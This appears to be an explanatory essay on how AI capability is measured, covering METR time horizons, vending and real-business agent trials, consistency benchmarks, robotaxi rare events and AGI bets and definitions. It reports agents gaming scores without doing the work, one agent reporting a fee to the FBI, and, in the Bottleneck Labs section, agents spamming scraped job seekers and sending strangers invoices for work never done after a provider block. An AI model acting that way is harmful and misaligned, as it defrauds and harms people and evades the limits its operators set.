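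In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Metavert reports that, on tasks longer than eight hours, METR's reviewers also judged at least 16 per cent of the apparent successes illegitimate because the agent had got the score without properly doing the work.

The forum user ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the trend to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. But if METR's human times were systematically off by as much as individual people differ from each other, every horizon could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 12-hour horizon could be anything from 5 to 28 hours.

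Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. A model could therefore go from a time horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 with fairly little improvement, while going from 30 minutes to five hours, also a tenfold increase, is much harder. The early part of METR's curve probably makes progress look faster than it was, but this doesn't apply to the growth from five hours to twelve.

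METR updated its tests on 20 November. In the update's title, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say that capabilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarizes press coverage of the update. METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some capabilities were still growing exponentially.

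### Clean tasks and ordinary work

METR's tasks have clear instructions and a result that a program can check, and they seldom involve other people. METR compares its human times to those of a new employee or a freelance contractor, since someone who already knows a project would be faster. It found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their success drops substantially when someone judges the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks.

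The results of the open-ended tasks in the November update support the same conclusion. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. According to Newsroom America, METR still rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this work, while models from a year earlier had been clearly below it.

The gap appears even larger in companies' own records. OpenAI's agents finished 46 per cent of research tasks of two to four hours without human help, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compares such records with METR's trend, which he says implied an 80 per cent horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September. That is 133 times the horizon for real work inside OpenAI and 177 times the one for Google,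 so the internal horizons work out to about 12 and 9 minutes.

Naam derived the figure of 26.7 hours from a general index of AI capability; METR did not measure it. He also chose the 80 per cent success level, which a few impossible tasks can easily affect. If a tenth of employees' requests were impossible for anyone, an agent would have to succeed at 89 per cent of the others to reach 80 per cent overall. Naam discusses this objection and still thinks the forecasts are badly wrong. Even if his ratios were ten times too large, a manager who used METR's chart to decide what to delegate would be disappointed.

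*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a smaller test in which the research organization Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's work. None of the models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's capability index, met the standard the organization expects of an employee.

### A simulated vending machine

Vending-Bench, from the company Andon Labs in February 2025, tests plan repair more directly by having an agent run a simulated vending machine business. The agent writes to suppliers, orders stock, sets prices and pays a daily fee. These tasks aren't difficult on any given day, but orders arrive late, demand changes, and a bad week affects the weeks after it.

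In the first version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made more money on average than the one person who tried the task, but even the best models failed in some runs. Typically, an agent wrongly assumed that a delivery had arrived, then drew increasingly far-fetched conclusions instead of checking the stock and waiting. One model decided that the daily fee was a cybercrime and tried to report it to the FBI. A late delivery requires only a very small change of plan, so these agents were failing to revise their plans rather than struggling with long calculations.

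Vending-Bench 2, released in November 2025, lasts a simulated year and includes suppliers who cheat. *Evaluating long horizon agent performance* (2026) describes how GPT-5.1 paid suppliers before receiving the goods and paid far too much for cans of soda. By then, models stayed coherent for much longer, and their main weakness was business judgment. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy would make about $63,000 in the year. Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000 in February 2026.

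The $63,000 figure comes from a calculation, not from a person playing the game, so it may be out of reach for most people as well. The suppliers and customers are simulated, so an agent that cheats them harms nobody, and an agent that goes bankrupt can start again.

### Fifteen real businesses

On 30 November 2026, Andon Labs let three models start real companies. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes the rules. Each model ran five businesses, each with $1,000, a bank account, a debit card, web hosting and email. The agents had to think of the products themselves and got no human help. They could not send unsolicited messages, and they had to offer easy refunds and deliver within 24 hours.

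Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists the sales and losses of all 15. The averages in the table follow from its figures.

| Model | Sales, five businesses | Average loss | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 | $18 and $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 | $95 and $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 | $130 and $311 |

Andon Labs ranks the models by profit, so Astra came first without selling anything. According to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), Astra had concluded that doing nothing would be most profitable, which Andon Labs attributes more to pessimism than to data. An agent that spent nothing would have beaten all three models. The ranking is therefore a poor guide to which model is best at business, and Claude's 11 sales, worth $698, are arguably the most impressive result in the table. Claude's average depends heavily on one company, Same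 Day Funeral Programs, which made two sales and lost $503. Its other four companies lost $128 on average.

The trial also doesn't show that the models can't run a business, because it lasted only 77 hours. A person who opened an online shop would often have lost money after three days too. In that time an agent can hardly learn which advertisements work, let alone change its product and try again. Unlike the other tests, the trial had real customers who could ignore the product, but it was too short to test planning over months.

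Bottleneck Labs gave seven AI agents $300 and a computer each and told them to make as much money as possible (*7 AI models ran real businesses*, 2026). After 72 hours they had earned nothing. Most were deliberately idle for the majority of that time, and one slept for more than 40 hours without a break.

Two of the agents did active harm. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 email addresses of job seekers from a public forum and sent them spam. Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its providers blocked it, so it sent strangers invoices instead, for $12,431 of work it had never done. The switch was successful plan repair in a narrow sense, because the agent found another way to pursue its instruction. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices immediately but could not take back emails that people had already read.

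## Unusual cases and consistent answers

An agent that runs a business will eventually face a situation it wasn't prepared for, such as a supplier going bankrupt halfway through an order. It must also answer the same routine question correctly hundreds of times. An average test score is a poor measure of either ability, because a model that scores 95 per cent might fail only on unusual cases or might make random mistakes on one question in twenty.

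### Inside and outside the training data

Suppose a shop trains a small model to predict ice-cream sales from the temperature, using data from days between 10 and 30 degrees. Predicting sales at 22 degrees is interpolation, because 22 is within the range of the training data. Predicting them at 42 degrees is extrapolation, because 42 is outside that range. A 42-degree day is also an outlier, since it is unlike any in the data. A line that fits well up to 30 degrees may be badly wrong at 42, when customers stay indoors.

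Distribution shift, the difference between the cases a system trains on and those it meets in use, can happen without a single outlier. Suppose a driving system makes a mistake on 1 per cent of dry trips and 10 per cent of snowy ones. It will make mistakes on 1.09 per cent of trips in a city where one trip in 100 is snowy, and on 5.5 per cent in a city where half are, even though it trained on both kinds of trip.

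*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes a related reason why users may find a model worse than its benchmark scores suggest. Suppose a model's knowledge has two gaps, one nine times as wide as the other, and its typical error in each gap is proportional to the gap's width. A benchmark that tests each gap once would give an average error of (1 + 9) / 2 = 5. But nine out of ten user questions that fall in a gap would fall in the wide one, so the average error users meet there would be 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.2.

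Outliers in the ice-cream data are easy to identify because anyone can look up the hottest day. They are harder to identify for large language models, because developers seldom publish the training data and there is too much of it for anyone to read. Even someone with full access would have to decide which similarities between a test and the training data matter. Mystery Blocksworld, for example, kept the logic of an existing puzzle but described it in new words.

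The claim that models fail on outliers can also become circular. If a critic assumes that a model has seen something similar whenever it succeeds, and calls the case an outlier whenever it fails, no result could count against the claim. Researchers can avoid this by saying in advance which cases are new and why, or by training a model on data they control.

### Marcus's even and odd numbers

Gary Marcus controlled the data in his 1998 experiment. He trained small neural networks to copy binary numbers, but used only even numbers, which always end in 0. The networks could then copy new even numbers but not odd ones. Marcus (2020), in *The Next Decade in AI*, gives examples like these:

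| Input | Typical human answer | Typical network answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1110 | 1110 | 1110 |
| 1001 | 1001 | 1000 |
| 1111 | 1111 | 1110 |

In a network of this kind, training changes the strength of a connection only when its input is not zero. The last digit was always 0 in training, so training never changed the connections from it, and the network learned to output 0 for the last digit whatever the input. *Neural Arithmetic Logic Units* (2018) found a similar weakness with ordinary numbers. Networks trained to reproduce numbers between −5 and 5 made errors that grew rapidly outside that range.

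Marcus told Hoffmann that such networks get the equivalent of a list of all the even numbers, but miss what "even number" means. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because its examples also fit another rule, "copy the first three digits, then write 0". *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) makes the general point that, for any limited range of training data, infinitely many processes agree inside the range and differ outside it. The learner therefore needs an assumption that favours one of them. According to *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap* (2021), people find Marcus's task easy because the match between input and output positions is obvious to them.

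Researchers can build that assumption into a network. In *Extrapolation in NLP*, Jeff Mitchell and colleagues (2018) tried a convolutional network, which applies the same rule at every position. Its average error on odd numbers was close to zero, compared with 0.99 for a simple network without the assumption. Marcus had therefore found a limit of one common design, not of neural networks in general.

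The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich replied to Marcus that no method really extrapolates. He argued that apparent extrapolation is interpolation in a representation that makes the old and new cases look alike. The convolutional network represents a 1 in the last place similarly to a 1 in the first place, which appeared many times in its training data.

Defenders of large language models can similarly reply that odd numbers are no longer new to a model trained on millions of pages of arithmetic and computer code. Marcus's result is therefore poor evidence about what current models can copy. But even with broader training data, some cases are still new, and outsiders don't know which ones.

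### Changing a familiar problem

One way to look for that boundary is to change a problem that models have probably seen. Marcus told Hoffmann that an Apple study from October 2024 had found basically the same weakness in language models as his own experiment. In that study, *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, into templates and made 50 versions of each with different names and numbers.

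Most of the 25 models did worse on the new versions than on the originals, and changing the numbers lowered their accuracy more than changing the names. Adding irrelevant clauses had a much larger effect, lowering accuracy by as much as 65 per cent. In the kiwi problem described earlier, o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that models copy reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically. They also wrote that nobody would expect a schoolchild who understood the mathematics to be confused by a change of names, although they did not test this with schoolchildren.

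The evidence on changed numbers has since weakened. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated this part with 20 of the models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. With only 100 original problems, a score of 90 per cent has a margin of error of about six points either way, so a small drop can easily be chance. They also found that the new versions contained larger numbers, which explained the drop in half of the eight models. Arithmetic errors with larger numbers do not show that a model misunderstood the problem. However, Długosz and colleagues did not retest the irrelevant clauses, which had produced the most striking drops.

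A later paper, *GSM-SEM* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026), changed the problems more thoroughly. It rewrote the story but kept the numbers and the answer, so a plague infecting people might become a rumour spreading among them. It also rewrote problems from GSM-Symbolic and from GSM-Plus, an earlier set that includes changed operations and irrelevant sentences. The table shows how many percentage points each model lost compared with the original GSM8K problems.

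| Model | GSM8K, rewritten | GSM-Symbolic, rewritten | GSM-Plus, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (medium effort) | 2.6 | 7.6 | 9.1 |
| o3 | 3.4 | 8.7 | 9.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.5 | 6.7 | 11.5 |
| GPT-5.1 (medium effort) | 4.5 | 11.8 | 18.4 |
| Average of 14 models | 4.0 | 8.3 | 13.5 |

Some of these losses come from harder questions. One version of a shopping problem says the customer has $11 left, while another says she has 1 per cent of her $1,100 left, which adds a step. The researchers also filtered out many rewrites that three other models agreed on, and the size of the drop depends on how strictly they filtered. At the strictest setting, the average relative drop was about 28 per cent.

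A few faulty rewrites provided clearer evidence of memorization. Their numbers had changed, which should have changed the correct answer, but models sometimes still gave the answer to the original. When Singh and colleagues rewrote problems from other benchmarks, scores fell by about 5 per cent on one from 2022 and not at all on one from November 2025. This would be expected if models had memorized part of the older benchmark, though the two also test different skills.

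Other recent studies suggest that stronger models cope well with superficial changes. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) applied increasingly large changes to the same 100 problems Apple had used. The stronger models mostly tolerated new wording and formats but did badly on questions with an impossible premise, where the right response was to point out the problem. *FormInv* (2026) restated mathematical theorems in equivalent ways and found that models' answers changed more often on harder theorems. On those theorems, the two reasoning models were the most stable of the nine tested.

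### Average accuracy and consistency

Consistency means being right on every repeat and every close variant of a question. Here are two made-up models with the same average accuracy:

| | Average accuracy | Right on all eight tries at a question |
|---|---|---|
| Model A: right 90% of the time on every question | 90% | 0.9<sup>8</sup> ≈ 43% |
| Model B: always right on 90% of questions, always wrong on the rest | 90% | 90% |

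The calculation for model A is the same as for errors that build up over the steps of a long task, except that model A repeats a single task. Asking model A three times and taking the majority answer would raise its accuracy to about 97 per cent. This would not help model B, but its users could learn which questions it gets wrong and give those to somebody else.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) separates consistency from robustness and predictability. Robustness is how well a system performs when conditions change, and predictability includes whether it can detect when it is likely to fail. A model that is often wrong but flags its uncertain answers may be safer to use than a more accurate model that never does.

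### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested the consistency of 18 models on questions that most people find easy. Google released the test in November 2026. Its 544 questions form 136 families, each with one original question and three variants that require the same skill. In one question, models see a picture of coffee mugs and must count the mugs at the front that have no steam rising from them. Others require models to sort a list or follow a formatting instruction.

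Each model answered every question six times, without tools. If it was right c times out of six, the estimated chance that four tries would all be right is

(number of ways to choose 4 from c) ÷ (number of ways to choose 4 from 6)

If five of the six answers are right, this is 5 ÷ 15, or one third. The score for a family is the product of the results for its four questions, so it estimates the chance of getting all 16 tries right. A model that gave 23 right answers and one wrong answer on a family would have 96 per cent accuracy but a consistency score of 33 per cent.

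| Model | Right on one try | Right on four tries at a question | Right on all 16 tries in a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 60.9% | 25.6% |

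The top five models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time on one try, but they averaged 86 per cent on whole families. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, resembles model B in getting the same few questions wrong nearly every time, so its drop is mostly not evidence of erratic behaviour. If it had instead slipped at random on 2.2 per cent of tries, it would have got all 16 right in about 70 per cent of families, well below its actual score of 92.4 per cent. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on all six tries.

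Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely fail because they lack the ability, since they solve nearly every family at least once. That standard is very low, because one right answer in 16 tries is enough. A model that could count the mugs in one picture but never in the other three would meet it. The failures may still have more to do with particular pictures than with counting in general. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while models made very few errors on the other three.

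About 73 per cent of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging the direction of an arrow. This figure is approximate because another AI model sorted the errors, though a second sorting model got a similar result, 72 per cent. The figure also reflects the weaker models more than the best ones, because the two lowest-scoring models gave a third of all the wrong answers.

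More reasoning helped far less with pictures than with text. When the researchers lowered Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort, its consistency score fell from 97.5 to 55.1 per cent on mathematical and rule-following questions but only from 69.9 to 66.8 per cent on vision. Longer reasoning usually doesn't help a model that has misread a picture, because it still reasons from the same mistake. In about 8 per cent of wrong answers, models either missed a changed detail and answered a familiar version of the question, or accepted a false premise.

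The results give little evidence about whether models can recognize their own mistakes. Claude models expressed doubt in 39 per cent of the cases they got wrong, compared with 14 per cent for Google's models and 7 per cent for OpenAI's. But nobody counted how often the models expressed doubt when they were right, so a user can't tell whether the doubt is a useful warning.

### Questions chosen because models failed them

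Humanity's First Exam includes only easy questions that models have got wrong. At least one of five models had to get each original question wrong at least once in four tries, and each variant had to cause at least one failure in a panel of seven. Because of this selection, a model that gets 3 per cent of these questions wrong probably makes mistakes on a far smaller share of everyday questions of the same difficulty.

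Choosing questions this way also selects faulty ones, because a model that answers correctly is marked wrong when the answer key is wrong. Kelly and colleagues checked the 251 families that had passed a test on people and removed 115, mostly for ambiguity, inaccurate answers or unsuitable variants. Some faults may remain, since an AI model that reviewed the wrong answers judged 3 per cent of them possibly correct.

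The selection is less of a problem for comparisons between models, since 16 of the 18 models came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions. But the test could miss new weaknesses. If all the panel models could do something that a later model could not, the test would not include a question about it.

### How often people get them wrong

Four people answered each original question, working alone with pen and paper. On the questions in the final test, they were right 90.8 per cent of the time. All of the top 12 models did better than this on one try, though the exam was designed to be easy for people. The human figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers had dropped every question that fewer than three of the four people solved. On all 315 candidate questions, people were right 80.3 per cent of the time.

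Many of the human errors were slips. When asked to list the capital letters in a sentence, three of the four people left one out or added one. People did best on the candidate questions about pictures (84 per cent) and worst on mathematical and rule-following ones (76 per cent), while models had the opposite pattern. Descriptions of the test as "easy" therefore mean that people can easily understand the questions, not that they always answer them correctly.

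Nobody measured people's consistency. If a person had a 90.8 per cent chance of being right on each try and all errors were independent, they would get 16 in a row right only 21 per cent of the time. If their errors were all on the same few families, they would get all 16 right about 91 per cent of the time. Human consistency could be anywhere between these figures, so the models' average of 86 per cent could be better or worse than it.

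Other tests of supposedly easy questions have even less human data. Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* describes a set of trick questions on which people scored 84 per cent, but that score comes from only nine people, who answered only some of the questions.

### Rare events on the road

Self-driving cars show why a good average may not be enough. Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several American cities, reported that its cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025. By its own comparison, they had 91 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

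Deaths are too rare for a comparison on this scale. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organization RAND calculated how far a fleet would have to drive without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it was safer than people. American drivers then had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which gives

3 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

Miles driven before a software change are weaker evidence of how a self-driving car performs after it, and measuring how the car handles one unusual situation takes far more driving.

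School buses are one such situation. When a bus stops and shows its flashing lights, other drivers usually have to stay stopped even if the road ahead is clear. In late 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, counted at least 19 times that Waymo cars had illegally passed its buses, some of them after Waymo had changed its software to fix the problem. The company recalled the software in more than 3,000 cars that December, and federal safety investigators opened an inquiry in January 2026. The cars had certainly met school buses before, so the problem was that they didn't apply a special rule reliably, rather than that the situation was new to them.

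A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 was closer to a true outlier. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a person at the company to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But so many requests arrived at once that the replies were slow, and stationary cars blocked some streets. Each car had detected its own uncertainty, which is usually a strength, but the designers had not prepared for thousands of dark lights on the same afternoon.

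Developers can use simulation to train AI systems on some rare events. In February 2026 Waymo announced a simulator, based on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, that can generate scenes such as a tornado or an elephant in the road. This turns some outliers into ordinary training cases, but only those that somebody thinks to simulate, and the things simulated have to behave enough like real ones.

People also make mistakes in these situations. Surveys of American school-bus drivers imply that motorists illegally pass stopped buses tens of millions of times a year. The Austin figures can't show whether Waymo's cars were worse than the average driver unless we know how many stopped buses each group met. But a fault in Waymo's software may be in every car that runs it, whereas one motorist ignoring a bus doesn't make other motorists more likely to do so.

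## Criteria for general ability named in advance

Waymo's cars look safer than human drivers if one counts serious crashes, but less impressive if one counts the school buses they passed illegally. Someone who chooses the measure after seeing the figures can reach either conclusion. Claims about general intelligence have the same problem. Believers can point to whatever the newest model does best, and critics can stop caring about a test once a model passes it.

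Naming the test and the pass mark in advance prevents both, but it also lets developers train for the test. A held-out set helps, as does using items that don't exist yet. For example, the test could be to explain the plot of a film that comes out next year. Developers would know the task but couldn't train a model on the film.

### Five tests for Elon Musk

In May 2022 Elon Musk said that he expected AGI by 2029. The next day Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, offered to bet him $100,000 that AI in 2029 would not be able to:

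1. watch a film and say accurately what is going on, including the characters' conflicts and motives
2. read a novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text
3. work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen
4. reliably write bug-free programs of more than 10,000 lines from a description in ordinary language
5. turn arbitrary published proofs into a form that a computer can check.

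Musk would win if AI could do at least three. The technology writer Vivek Wadhwa and others soon matched the stake. *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022) repeated the offer. Musk had not replied a week after the original letter.

In June 2024 Marcus added a requirement that a single system pass the three tests. This made the bet harder for Musk to win, but Marcus dated the change and explained that three separate systems would not be general. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a framework for judging claims about AGI, distinguishes openly declared revisions like this from quietly narrowing a standard after seeing the results.

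### The bet with Miles Brundage

Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, accepted a different bet on 30 December 2024. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists its ten tasks. Marcus and Brundage kept four of the five tests above and dropped the cooking test, partly because Brundage had paid less attention to robotics. They added six tasks, including three that require work at the level of a Pulitzer, an Oscar and a Nobel Prize.

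Brundage wins if AI can do eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027. If he loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice, and if he wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. A bettor who cared only about the money would need to be about 91 per cent sure of winning to accept those odds. Forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17 per cent chance in January 2025.

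The ten tasks can't each have a completely separate system, though some tailoring is allowed. A panel of judges will decide whether each task is feasible at a modest cost, for example $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. AI could therefore pass a task that nobody had yet asked it to do, which makes it hard to keep score before the deadline. Marcus wrote in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026* that no system had solved more than four of the tasks in 2025, and perhaps none had solved any. *On Progress Toward AGI* quotes him as saying in September 2026 that he knew of no AI that had succeeded at any of them.

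The table gives a judgment of each task based on evidence up to December 2026. The bet's judges have not ruled on any of them.

| Task | Musk offer | Brundage bet | December 2026 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understand a new film | yes | yes | unclear | models accept video but still misread simple pictures |
| Understand a new novel | yes | yes | probably met | strong reading scores since 2025 |
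| Cook in any kitchen | yes | no | unmet | robots' longest task sequences last minutes |
| Write 10,000 lines without a bug | yes | yes | unmet | no good evidence of reliability at this level |
| Convert published proofs | yes | yes | unclear | needs a trial on 20 papers |
| Write biographies and obituaries of newspaper quality | no | yes | unclear | depends on avoiding invented facts |
| Learn almost any new video game | no | yes | unclear | near-perfect scores, but only on grid games |
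| Write persuasive legal briefs with no invented cases | no | yes | unclear | software can check citations, but not persuasiveness |
| Write a Pulitzer-level book | no | yes | unmet | no convincing example |
| Write an Oscar-level screenplay | no | yes | unmet | no convincing example |
| Make a Nobel-level discovery | no | yes | unclear | depends on how one counts the mathematical proofs of 2026 |

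Cooking is the criterion that AI systems most clearly fail to meet. *The Memo* (LifeArchitect.ai, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 controlled a humanoid robot that could tie knots, seal plastic bags and carry out sequences of tasks lasting several minutes. Cooking dinner usually takes longer, and in an unfamiliar kitchen the robot would first have to find the pans.

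Most professional programmers would also fail the programming test, so an AI's failure is poor evidence that it programs worse than people. A programmer who makes one mistake per 1,000 lines, at random, will make ten on average in a program of 10,000 lines. To have even a 50 per cent chance of making none, the programmer can make only about one mistake per 14,000 lines.

After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns, Marcus and Brundage made the test on proofs easier by limiting it to papers whose background is already in libraries of computer-checked mathematics, or close to it. The test is still hard because the system has to convert all 20 papers correctly. A system that converted each paper correctly 95 per cent of the time would pass only 36 per cent of the time.

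A prediction in *Hurtling through 2026* provides some evidence about the literary tasks. It required AI to produce an original text adventure with ten hours of play, or a visual novel, from a one-paragraph prompt, and the result had to be at least as good as particular admired games. Two AI models that reviewed the predictions agreed that this had clearly not happened yet. Writing such a game is a different task from writing a Pulitzer-level book, but both require a long original work that stays good throughout.

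Brundage wins only if AI fails no more than two tasks. If it can write neither the book nor the screenplay, it has to pass all the others, including the bug-free program and the discovery.

### Whether Marcus moved the goalposts

On 6 September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived" after the release of GPT-6 Astra. Marcus replied that Huang had given no evidence or definition. In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, the consultancy Forrester accused Marcus of moving the goalposts. It said he had helped write a definition of AGI but then shifted the debate to the ten tasks, some of which look more like superintelligence.

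The dates do not support this, since Marcus and Brundage published their tasks 10 months before the definition and 20 months before Astra. But Forrester is right that the tasks are a poor definition of human-level intelligence, because hardly anyone could do eight of them. Marcus and Brundage agreed only that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality; failure at three would not be strong evidence against it.

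Forrester also published its criteria in advance, in August 2025. Its lowest stage of AGI requires a system to act effectively within one domain under close supervision, and it judges that Astra now qualifies. Forrester did not change its criteria to fit Astra, but this one is not a good test of general ability, because a system that works in only one domain is not general in the usual sense of the word.

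### Ten abilities from human intelligence tests

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which Marcus helped to write, defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To make this measurable, it uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built by looking for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. The theory places general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and many narrow abilities below those.

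Hendrycks and colleagues adapt ten broad abilities to AI and weight each at 10 per cent of the total score. They leave out physical skills. Their tests are task descriptions with examples, so people can grade a system by hand and use the best tests available at the time.

| Area (maximum 10) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
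| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Storing memories means learning something and still knowing it later, such as the ending of a novel draft that a user shared the day before. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the lack of this ability to amnesia. Developers often work around this gap by putting a long record into the model's input or letting the model search for documents. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" because they use a strength in one area to hide a weakness in another.

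Whether that is fair depends on what one is testing. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, argue for testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people use. They accept the awkward consequence that a model then seems to become more intelligent when someone builds better software around it. A system that kept good notes could do well on a test of everyday usefulness and still score zero for learning from experience.

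The totals are now old. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the definition still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November, also relied on the published scores. Later models would almost certainly do better at reasoning about new problems, given their results on the ARC tests, but their memory scores are harder to guess.

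### The trouble with averages

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could get a total score of 90 per cent with no long-term memory. They recommend reporting all ten scores and say that other weights could be reasonable.

In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) argues that equal weights wrongly treat all failures as equivalent, since a slow system can still learn but one that retains nothing can't build on its experience. He suggests basing the weights partly on how closely each ability tracks general intelligence in people, and his example gives 14 per cent to reasoning, 6 to speed and only 7 to storing memories. With those weights, GPT-5's total is about 64 per cent, higher than with equal weights, because they reduce the penalty for failing to store memories, which he considers a serious weakness.

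His other proposal deals with that weakness better. He would test a system, wait a day or more, and test it again without giving it access to the earlier conversation. A drop from 70 to 30 per cent would mean the first test had measured something temporary.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, keeps equal weights but changes the average. With an ordinary average, a high score in mathematics can make up for a zero in memory. A geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the result zero. Fourati combines a range of averages, from the ordinary one to some stricter than the geometric mean. On this combined measure, GPT-5 falls to 24 per cent from 58, his figure for its ordinary average, and GPT-4 falls to 7 per cent from 27.

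This reflects the idea that a general system must not have a crippling weakness. However, Fourati has to replace each zero with a tiny positive number, and the result depends heavily on the number he chooses. His geometric mean for GPT-5 is 16 per cent, but it would have been about 39 if he had counted each zero as 1 per cent. The figure of 24 is therefore no more objective than the 57 it was meant to correct.

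The frameworks published in 2026 differ even on which abilities to include. Burnell and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, list ten, including attention, social cognition and metacognition (knowing about one's own thinking). They propose comparing each system with a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school and reporting the share it beats at each ability. They score no models, and say that several of the ten abilities lack good tests. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) gives half of its generality score to sensory and motor ability, so a system with perfect reasoning but no such ability would get 50 per cent.

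### ARC-AGI-4 and the invention gap

When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI. It repeated this in September, after GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect result. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, but its games have fixed rules and definite goals. Also, no model had mastered the games with the standard harness. The best score with that harness in December was 81.2 per cent, by Claude Fable 5.2.

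ARC-AGI-4 is due in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, it will test what the organizers call the invention gap, with tasks that need new ideas rather than known ones. This standard predates Astra's success, since ARC Prize was already saying by November 2025 that only people were capable of open-ended innovation and discovery.

However, ARC Prize designs each test around tasks that people can do and current AI can't. Low scores at the launch of ARC-AGI-4 would partly result from that choice, so they would be only weak evidence that AI is far from general intelligence. How quickly the scores rise will be more informative.

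Invention is also hard to score. Burnell and colleagues note that people usually call something creative if it is new and good, but that judging what is good is subjective. Mathematics is an exception, because a proof is either valid or not.

### Whether the proofs of 2026 are inventions

According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol had proved the cycle double cover conjecture by July 2026. The conjecture is that if no single line in a network of points and lines is the only link between two parts, one can choose closed loops that together use every line exactly twice. The mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, later proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. OpenAI also produced a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move under an outside force.

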